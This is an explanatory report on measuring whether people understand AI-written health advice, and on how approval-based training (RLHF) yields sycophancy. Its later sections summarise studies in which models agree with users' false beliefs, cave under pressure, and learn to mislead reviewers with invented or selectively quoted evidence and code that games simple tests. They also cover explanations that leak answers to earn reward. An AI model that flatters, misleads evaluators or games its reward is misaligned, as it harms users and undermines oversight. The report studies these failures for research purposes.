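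At that rate, a test of twelve questions could contain one or two with a disputed answer, so a person has to check each question against the explanation. Even a question with an agreed answer may not distinguish people who understood from people who did not, so the questions still need a pilot.

The same project produced a more favorable figure, which *AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025) repeats. In more than 80% of surveys, respondents reported that a GPT-4 summary had improved their understanding of one of the trials. This figure reflects self-rated understanding, not scores on GPT-4's questions.

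A model could also mark the restatements, but the researcher should first compare its marks with those the two people settled on. If its kappa with those marks is about as high as the two people's kappa with each other, it could mark the rest, with people checking a sample. The comparison should include plenty of restatements that are fluent but wrong, like Daniel's. The marking model should be different from the one that gave the advice, in case the two share misunderstandings.

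### Setting a pass mark

Medicines regulators have already had to decide how many people must understand a text before it is good enough. In the European Union, companies must consult patients to make sure a medicine's leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use". *KMAG 19 Readability* illustrates one acceptable method, in which an interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions in no more than 45 minutes. The company revises the leaflet until a round of 10 people gives satisfactory results, then tests the final version on 10 more.

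For each question, at least 16 of the 20 people must find the information, answer correctly and show that they could act on it. The 16 can be different people each time, but a high score on one question cannot make up for a low score on another. The guideline also forbids easy questions written to ensure success.

The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* bases the figure on a standard that 90% of people find the information and 90% of those understand it, so 81% do both, or roughly 16 in 20. Interviewers often count information as not found if someone takes more than two minutes to find it.

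Twenty people are enough to reveal serious problems but too few to measure comprehension precisely. If only 65% of all patients could answer a question, at least 16 of 20 participants would answer it correctly about 12% of the time. Good leaflets can also fail the test. If 90% of patients could answer each of 12 questions, and the answers were independent, at least one question would get fewer than 16 correct answers about 41% of the time. The method is mainly useful for improving a leaflet between rounds.

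The FDA sets no universal pass mark. Companies choose a target for each important message before the study, with higher targets for messages that matter more to safety. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval must be above the target, so a small study needs a higher score than a large one.

The FDA applied this rule to a label it had designed for naloxone, an emergency treatment for opioid overdose. *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports comprehension targets of 90% for calling the emergency number immediately, 85% for the other steps, and 80% for knowing what the drug treats and recognising an overdose. Of 710 participants, 641 (90.3%) understood that they should call at once. But the confidence interval ran from 87.9% to 92.4%, and because its lower end was below 90%, the label missed its most important target.

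The FDA's reviewers accepted the label anyway, but recommended that companies look for clearer wording. They argued that the result was close, the markers had been strict, and other analyses suggested better comprehension. Accepting it may have been sensible for a drug that saves lives, but researchers who decide what is close enough after seeing the results can excuse almost any failure. They should decide in advance what they will do after a near miss and write it into the study plan.

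The health service needs one standard for the explanations and another for the participants. For the explanations, it could follow the FDA in setting a target of 80% for each application question. If each group has 150 people, 75 will receive the right advice on a given topic. At least 67 of them (89%) must answer correctly for the lower limit of the confidence interval to exceed 80%. A 90% target would require 73 correct answers.

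A participant passes if she correctly answers all four application questions about the right advice she received. Even if people got each question right 88% of the time, only 60% would pass, assuming the questions were independent. Answers about the planted errors do not count towards the pass, but the researcher marks them against what the adviser said to see whether people who rejected the wrong advice had understood it.

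### How many people to recruit

Suppose the researcher expects 60% of people to pass after the usual explanation and wants to be able to detect a rise to 75% with teach-back. The number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.60 and $p_2$ is 0.75. The value of $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Both fit the error rates that the FDA recommends. So

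$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.1875)}{0.0225} \approx 149.2$$

which rounds up to 150 per group, or 450 people in all. If a fifth of them are likely to miss the second session, the researcher should recruit 188 per group. A 90% chance of detecting the rise would require 200 per group before allowing for dropouts.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the size of the expected improvement. *Development of Comprehensible Prescription Label Instructions*, the protocol for a Dutch study of pharmacy labels, used the same error rates and needed only 79 people per group, the number the formula gives for a rise from 60% to 80%. A rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 per group. The gains from repeat-back in surgery were small, so a study of 450 people could easily miss a real benefit.

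### Reading the results together

Here is one set of results that the study might produce:

| | No explanation | Usual explanation | Teach-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Accepted right advice | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

In this example, the usual explanation raised the pass rate by 40 percentage points and teach-back raised it by 55. If the health service had measured only comprehension, it would have adopted teach-back. But teach-back also made people more willing to accept whatever the adviser told them, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The service would need to make the adviser more accurate, or its advice easier to check, before adopting teach-back.

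### How the results can go wrong

The FDA recommends asking "Why did you say that?" after questions with two possible answers, to catch lucky guesses. A right answer with a reason that doesn't support it indicates guessing. The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" where that is the correct answer, because people who don't know the answer choose it as the responsible thing to say.

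If the group with no explanation does well on something few people know, the wording of the question or the recommendation has probably given the answer away. Another sign of leaked answers is that people do better on a question when it comes late in the test than early. Researchers can check for this by asking the questions in random order.

Participants in online studies may use a chatbot to answer open questions. In 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants recruited through Prolific and 83.7% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

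Only 67.4% of the flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension check correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. This is surprising because all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. The researchers suspect that these participants used chatbots for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Judging from the figures, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the platforms.

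In the health study, a polished restatement alongside wrong answers to simple questions would be the warning sign of chatbot use. Blocking pasted text does not reliably prevent it. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, though they had flagged only 8% there without the request.

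The researcher should make the same request, record typing and pasting with participants' consent, and report the results with and without the suspected cases. The researcher should also compare the number of suspected cases in each group, because teach-back requires more writing and might lead more participants to use a chatbot. Excluding those participants would leave an unusually diligent teach-back group. Face-to-face interviews avoid most of the problem but cost more.

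Study participants may read better than real users. Munduku recruited partly in university lecture halls and from a group of doctoral students, who may understand an explanation that many patients would not. The FDA wants companies to include people with low literacy and to measure literacy with a short reading test, because years of schooling don't reliably indicate it. In the naloxone study, 33.4% of participants had low literacy.

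An average can hide lower scores among people with low health literacy. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding of Medication Labeling* reports an average score of 92% for a leaflet about a melanoma drug, but people with low health literacy scored 86% and the others scored 95%. For one HIV leaflet, both groups scored 90%. The subgroups were small, with as few as 12 people, so the health service should recruit enough people with low health literacy to report their results separately.

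People who pass a comprehension test may still not behave safely. According to *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, 95% of people in one study understood the dose of the heartburn drug omeprazole, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days. But people may follow labels less well when they have to decide whether a drug suits them and then use it, partly because they must combine several pieces of information. The FDA therefore uses separate studies to observe how people choose and take a medicine. The health service could do something similar by asking consenting users of the real adviser, with no planted errors, which painkillers they took over the following month.

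## How training on approval produces agreement without understanding

The health study used thumbs-up ratings as one of several measurements. Developers also use such ratings to train assistants, and an assistant that learns to earn them does not necessarily learn to help people understand.

### From ratings to behaviour

Suppose the woman on warfarin had asked, "Ibuprofen is fine as long as I take it with food, isn't it?" The assistant writes one answer that agrees with her, because food protects the stomach, and another that warns her about bleeding. Raters choose the answer they prefer, and a *reward model*, which learns to predict such choices, scores each answer. The gap between the scores represents how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other. If 60% of raters would choose the agreeing answer, its score should be about 0.4 points higher. The developer then trains the assistant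 towards high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour.

Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It doesn't require anyone to look up whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same weakness in answers that give references. Someone has to check the references to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced, and checking takes a lot of work. Nobody tests whether the rater understood the answer either. The plausibility ratings that Chen and colleagues collected were almost unrelated to how well explanations helped people predict a model's answers.

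### When training amplifies agreement

Agreeing answers can become more common even if they score worse on average than corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Agreement with a user's false belief increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The change in the share of answers that agree is

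$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of answers that agreed and corrected before training, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of those two groups, and $Z$ is the average weight of all the answers.

Suppose the assistant has ten equally likely answers to the question about ibuprofen. Seven of them correct the woman, and each scores 1. Two say little more than "yes" and score 0. The last one agrees with her and adds a fluent explanation about protecting the stomach, and it scores 2. The average score is 1 for the corrections and 0.67 for the agreeing answers.

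| Each extra point multiplies an answer's weight by | Average weight of agreeing answers | Average weight of corrections | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.5 | 28.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 39.1% |
| 8 | 22 | 8 | 54.1% |

Gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer, because corrections score higher on average. Harder training favours whichever answer has the highest score, so the fluent wrong answer grows from 10% to 52% of all answers. The formula also shows that training has little to amplify if the assistant almost never agreed with the false belief before training, because $p_1$ is then close to zero.

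For gentle training, Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to how strongly raters prefer agreeing answers to corrections, measured in log-odds and averaged over all the pairs. Counting how often agreement wins can be misleading. If nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but a tenth, more reckless one wins only 1% of the time, the log-odds of the nine mild preferences add up to 3.6, while the single strong one counts for −4.6. The reward model would then favour correction on average, even though nine of the ten agreeing answers usually win. This result assumes the reward model can represent the raters' preferences accurately.

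Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so feedback can teach a model either to agree with a user's mistake or to correct it.

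A developer could subtract points from answers that agree with a false belief. In the ibuprofen example, where each point multiplies the weight by 4, taking 0.29 points off every agreeing answer would hold agreement at 30%. But this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also would not help a user who expressed no opinion and received a convincing wrong answer.

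### Answers that misled reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied that problem in models with about seven billion parameters, which were small for the time. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

Reviewers judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 reading reviewers had three minutes for each answer. The 10 programming reviewers, all students with experience of the language, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

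| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Reviewers' errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

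Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. In the first case, reviewers ended up making more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain why they rose.

Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. But the model's arguments had become more consistent, and their evidence, some of it invented or selectively quoted, was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests reviewers tended to write.

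Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on the two easiest tests instead of human ratings. They chose these tests because reviewers relied on similar ones, and the resulting reward matched reviewers' judgements almost as well as the reviewers matched one another. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

Reviewers with more time might have caught more of the errors, and a larger model might have had less need to bluff.

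### What a replication changed

The reading result also depended on how Wen and colleagues set up the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model was never given the passage, so its scores could not reflect whether an argument about the passage was true. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average passage. According to GPT-4o, about 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could usually do little except guess an answer and argue for it well.

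Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both models the whole passage and had Llama reason before it answered. Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which training raised the reward and lowered accuracy, did not recur. The change of model or prompt must also have mattered.

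Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the other reading reward. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They add that many developers also shorten their training texts. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention either choice.

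The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward cannot check the facts. Many users are in that position, including the woman on warfarin if she presses thumbs up without knowing how the two drugs interact. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

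### Evidence that agreement starts earlier

Approval training may not cause most sycophancy. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next, and includes RLHF and simpler methods that learn directly from pairs of answers.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families with a released version from each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued, how often it sided with the user's opinion on subjects such as politics, and how often it flattered or indulged people who asked for personal advice.

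| Behaviour | Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
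| Indulges the user in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Before preference training, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. Yang and colleagues attribute most sycophancy to pretraining and the example answers, and consider preference training a secondary and inconsistent cause.

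These results are compatible with the amplification theorem, which allows preference training to increase or decrease agreement. But they count against the common assumption that preference training is the main cause.

Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal pattern of activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training texts produced it. The example answers and the preference data produced it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. Within the preference data, however, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, as the usual account predicts.

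Approval may also have influenced the models earlier than the table suggests, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the example answers. Yang and colleagues could not measure this influence because the developers of those larger models have not released their training details. The three models they tested are also small. Removing preferences does not guarantee less agreement, since OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 11.7 points more often after a final training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

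### Yielding to a claim and yielding to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree partly because they have been measuring two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B." The other is giving up an answer when the user objects with something like "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The paper tests both on multiple-choice questions, using 13 model versions from five families.

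They argue that models learn to defer to claims during pretraining. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between sources or wordings, the pretrained and released versions of a model favoured the same one.

The models' tendency to give up an answer after an objection came mainly from training after pretraining. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, whereas the released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Depending on the recipe, preference training then reduced it, as in Tülu 3, or increased it, as in OLMo 2.

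This finding is hard to reconcile with the high rates at which Yang and colleagues' pretrained models abandoned correct answers. Differences between the tests may explain the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues' simulated users went on to offer justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection with no reason given. Pretrained models are also hard to test in conversation because they often produce malformed replies.

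Yao and colleagues also show why a low rate of changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer only when the effect of the user's claim is larger than the original answer's lead. A claim worth two points will overturn a lead of one point but not a lead of five, even though the model gives it the same weight both times. Later training made the leads much larger, so the model became less likely to abandon right answers after bad suggestions, but also less likely to change wrong answers when corrected.

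The main tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters and conversations of only two turns. Still, both studies suggest that changing only the preference stage would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

### The GPT-4o update

Training on users' approval can make a deployed assistant worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

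OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

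This is an early assessment by the company responsible, which changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. The assessment therefore can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Shapira and colleagues give a reason to suspect the ratings, though they have not tested it. They conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that matches it, even without seeking flattery. Hired raters who judge a stranger's question are less likely to have the same misconception.

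### How sycophantic current models are

Newer assistants still give way under sustained pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who was wrong, never conceded and made a new argument every turn. The study tested four commercial models on 100 questions based on a false claim and 100 based on a stereotype. A model counted as giving way once it stated the user's belief as a general truth.

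| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position in its first reply. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

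Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies they analysed in which the model gave way, so ignorance does not explain most of these failures. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but on the twelfth turn it agreed that they use weight sensors, even though its reasoning had identified this as a lie.

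A single sycophancy score can hide which kind of pressure a model yields to. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, by sending one follow-up message after each answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user added nothing, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more when the user disputed its answer (21.7 points) than when the user stated an opinion (13.1). Across ten of the models, how easily a model yielded to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how easily it yielded to the other.

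The researchers did not treat the consensus answers to the moral questions as the truth, so the figures measure how often a verdict changed, not how often it was wrong. On arithmetic problems, which have a known right answer, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Huang and Zhang found that Claude Opus 5 kept its position on the moral questions under both the opinion and the mild dispute, even when it had been close to undecided. This is some evidence that a current assistant can resist a single attempt to sway it, but a model that never changes its answer may also ignore a user who is right.

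## Training a model on tested understanding

Developers began training models on approval ratings partly because the ratings are easy to turn into a number. A comprehension test also produces a number, so a developer could reward an assistant for what readers can do after reading its explanation, whether or not they liked it.

### From a test score to a reward

The assistant writes several explanations of the same advice. A reader answers held-out questions after each one, and training makes the high-scoring explanations more likely. Let $K$ be the number of questions, and let $a_k(e)$ be 1 if the reader answers question $k$ correctly after reading explanation $e$ and 0 otherwise. Let $a_k(\varnothing)$ be the same for a reader who has seen no explanation. The comprehension reward is the uplift:

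$$R(e)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_k(e)-a_k(\varnothing)\right]$$

Suppose a reader can already answer two of five questions about warfarin and painkillers, and the assistant writes four explanations. The scores here are invented.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a sensible question! Paracetamol is the one for you." | 2 of 5 | 0 | −1.41 |
| "Take paracetamol, and avoid ibuprofen while you're on warfarin." | 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
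| "Avoid ibuprofen, because it could make you bleed." | 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Warfarin slows clotting, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen make bleeding more likely. Avoid all of them." | 4 of 5 | 0.4 | +1.41 |

The last column shows each reward after group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average (0.2) and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.14). Training then makes the fourth explanation more likely and the first less likely.

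Subtracting the reader's unaided score from all four scores doesn't change the last column, because GRPO compares explanations only within a group. The developer still needs the unaided score to find out whether the explanations help at all and to identify useless questions. If the reader always answers a question correctly unaided, that question can't show that one explanation is better than another.

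The answer key has to be based on what is true, not on what the assistant said. Otherwise, an assistant that clearly taught people to take ibuprofen with food would earn full marks even if that advice were wrong. This may be why so many of the experiments use chess or mathematics, where a program or a worked solution can supply the key.

### Why the readers are simulated

Training needs far more readings than people can provide. In one experiment, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model for 125 steps with 1,024 explanations at each step, for a total of 128,000. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 2,100 hours to read them. People also remember what they read, so someone who has learned from the fourth explanation that naproxen is dangerous cannot fairly test the first. A simulated reader can start each explanation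 with no memory of the others.

A simulated reader is useful only if it resembles the people it replaces. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two requirements. *Behavioural fidelity* means the simulator gives the answers a particular student would give unaided, including the wrong ones. *Guidance responsiveness* means it changes its answer when a tutor explains something.

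The warfarin questions show why both matter. A capable language model has already learned that naproxen is in the same drug family as ibuprofen, so it could answer the naproxen question after reading the second explanation, even though many people still could not. It would then give the two explanations the same reward. A simulator whose answers did not depend on the explanations would also reward them equally.

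### A chess tutor with a simulated student

Yang, Wang and colleagues built simulators of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. Few learners leave enough records to train a model on those records alone, so the researchers first trained a small model on the pooled records of many people, then adapted a copy to each learner. For chess, the pool held 100,000 records from 100 players, and each adaptation used 1,000 records from one player.

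They compared the chess simulators with GPT-5.4, which they told to play the student, and with Maia2, a model that predicts human moves from a player's rating:

| Simulator | Chose the player's actual move | Chose the best move after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the player's records | 51.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 playing the student | 23.2% | 71.9% |
| Maia2, which cannot read guidance | 45.4% | 27.2% |

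The first comparison somewhat favours the trained simulators, because their description of each player included Maia2's list of likely next moves and GPT-5.4's did not. In mathematics, where both had the same prompt, the trained simulators picked the student's actual answer from four options 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4.

The second column needs even more care. It records how often the simulator found the right move after guidance, but nobody knows how often the real players would have, because they never received the guidance. Language models wrote it afterwards for the study. A simulated student that understood everything at once would score 100% but be quite unlike a person. The researchers chose this target deliberately, partly because collecting real students' reactions to every piece of guidance would cost too much.

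They then used the pooled simulator to train a tutor. Each round began with a position in which a real player had gone wrong. The tutor wrote some guidance, the simulated student chose a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish compared the two moves. The basic reward was

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{improvement}}{500}\right)$$

The improvement is measured in hundredths of a pawn and limited to 1,500 in either direction. A gain of one pawn gives a reward of about 0.2, and a gain of five pawns gives 0.76. Larger gains add little, so a few very large ones cannot dominate the training. An illegal move gives a reward of −1.

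Eight competitive players judged guidance from three versions of the tutor without knowing which was which. They made 74 sets of ratings, covering 30 positions. A response counted as accurate if it had no seriously misleading factual error.

| Tutor | Accurate responses | Teaching quality (1–5) | Suits a student who likes to be asked questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
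| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with the trained simulator | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the trained simulator appears to be much better than the one trained with GPT-5.4, but its reward also had two components that the other tutor's reward lacked. One penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, for example by naming a piece that was not there. The other favoured Socratic explanations, which lead the student to the answer through questions.

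The extra components targeted the two measures on which the third tutor did best. A penalty for misdescribing the board should reduce factual errors whoever plays the student, and a reward for asking questions should raise scores from raters who have in mind a student who likes questions. No component targeted teaching quality, where the third tutor led the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 by only 0.23 points and the tutor without this training by only 0.32.

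Yang, Wang and colleagues reply that both components read the trained simulator's internal activity, which GPT-5.4 does not expose, so their benefits should be credited to the simulator too. That is a fair argument for having a simulator whose internal activity can be read, but it doesn't show that a realistic student improves a tutor. They labeled board errors partly with an ordinary chess program when training the first component, and that program could also have checked the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. To isolate the effect of the simulated student, the human study needed a fourth tutor trained with that student and neither component.

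The study was also small. The accuracy figures correspond to 67, 56 and 53 of 74 judgements, so the apparent harm from using GPT-5.4 amounts to three judgements. Several raters often judged the same response, so the evidence is weaker than 74 independent judgements would be. The third tutor still came first on every measure in every subgroup the researchers checked, including the ratings from the three strongest players. The researchers did not measure whether anyone learned any chess.

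### When the explanation gives away the answer

The chess reward depends on how the simulated student plays the position that the tutor has just discussed. If the tutor says "play queen to b4" and the student plays it, the reward is high, but the student has only followed the advice, which is acceptance in the terms used for the woman on warfarin. The trained chess simulators found the best move 99.6% of the time when guidance stated the correction directly, compared with 76.5% when it was Socratic.

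The component that favoured questions helped limit this problem. Under the published formula, an explanation with no trace of the Socratic style keeps only about 14% of its reward, so a tutor gains little by simply stating the move. A more direct test of understanding would give the student a different position in which the same idea works.

Cetin and colleagues encountered the simplest form of this leak, in which the explanation just states the answer. Their teacher model receives a mathematics or coding problem with its solution and writes an explanation for a student model. One problem is to find the range of $x^4+4x^2+4$ when $x$ is zero or more. A useful explanation would show that the expression equals 4 when $x$ is zero and grows without limit as $x$ increases. But if the reward depends only on the probability the student then assigns to the correct solution, the teacher can score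 just as well by writing "the answer is everything from 4 upwards".

Their reward therefore has two parts:

$$r=\big[\operatorname{avg}(\ell)+\alpha\min(\ell)\big]-\lambda\big[\operatorname{avg}(D)+\alpha\max(D)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability that the student gives to each token of the correct solution after reading the explanation. For each token of the explanation, $D$ compares the teacher's predictions, made with the solution in view, to the student's, made from the problem and the explanation so far. $D$ is large when a step seems natural only to someone who already knows the answer. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the weights. A bare statement of the answer scores well on the $\ell$ part but badly on the $D$ part.

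Using the maximum stops the teacher from hiding a leap among easy steps. Suppose one step has a $D$ of 5 and nine others have a $D$ of 0.1. Adding ninety more easy steps would cut the average from 0.59 to 0.15 but leave the maximum at 5.

The explanations taught something that carried over to new problems. Cetin and colleagues trained student models on about 17,000 of them, then tested the students on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A student with seven billion parameters averaged 49.5%, compared with 46.6% for one trained on edited reasoning from much larger models and 39.2% for one trained on neither. With 32 billion parameters, the student trained on the explanations averaged 73.2%, and the one trained on edited reasoning averaged 71.5%. These results may not apply to the woman on warfarin, who will read one explanation once, because the students were language models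 that learned by adjusting their parameters over thousands of examples.

The second part of the reward, which penalises whatever the reader would not have expected, may also suit mathematics better than medicine. Each step of a proof should follow from what the student already knows. But nothing in a question about ibuprofen implies that naproxen is a related drug, so the penalty could discourage the model from stating that fact, even though it is the most useful part of the explanation.

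Held-out questions are another defence, because a model cannot give away the answer to a question it did not anticipate. Over thousands of training rounds, though, it could learn what kinds of question to expect and fill its explanations with answers. The developer would have to keep writing new kinds of question and penalise longer explanations.

### How realistic simulated students are

Many researchers prompt a language model to behave like a student instead of training a simulator. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used a prompted student to train a tutor. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested simulators, including one with a lightly adapted version of that prompt, on about 1,900 online chats between middle-school pupils and human mathematics tutors. They had each simulator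 write the pupil's next message and compared it with what the pupil had written.

| Simulated student | Did the same kind of thing | Was right or wrong when the pupil was | Made the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning before it replied | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on pupils' messages | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
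| The same model, then trained on these measures of realism | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

The first column covers choices such as giving an answer to the problem. The last column covers only messages in which the pupil made a mistake. Training helped the simulators behave more like pupils in conversation, but even the best trained model, a smaller Llama, reproduced the pupil's mistake only 8.2% of the time.

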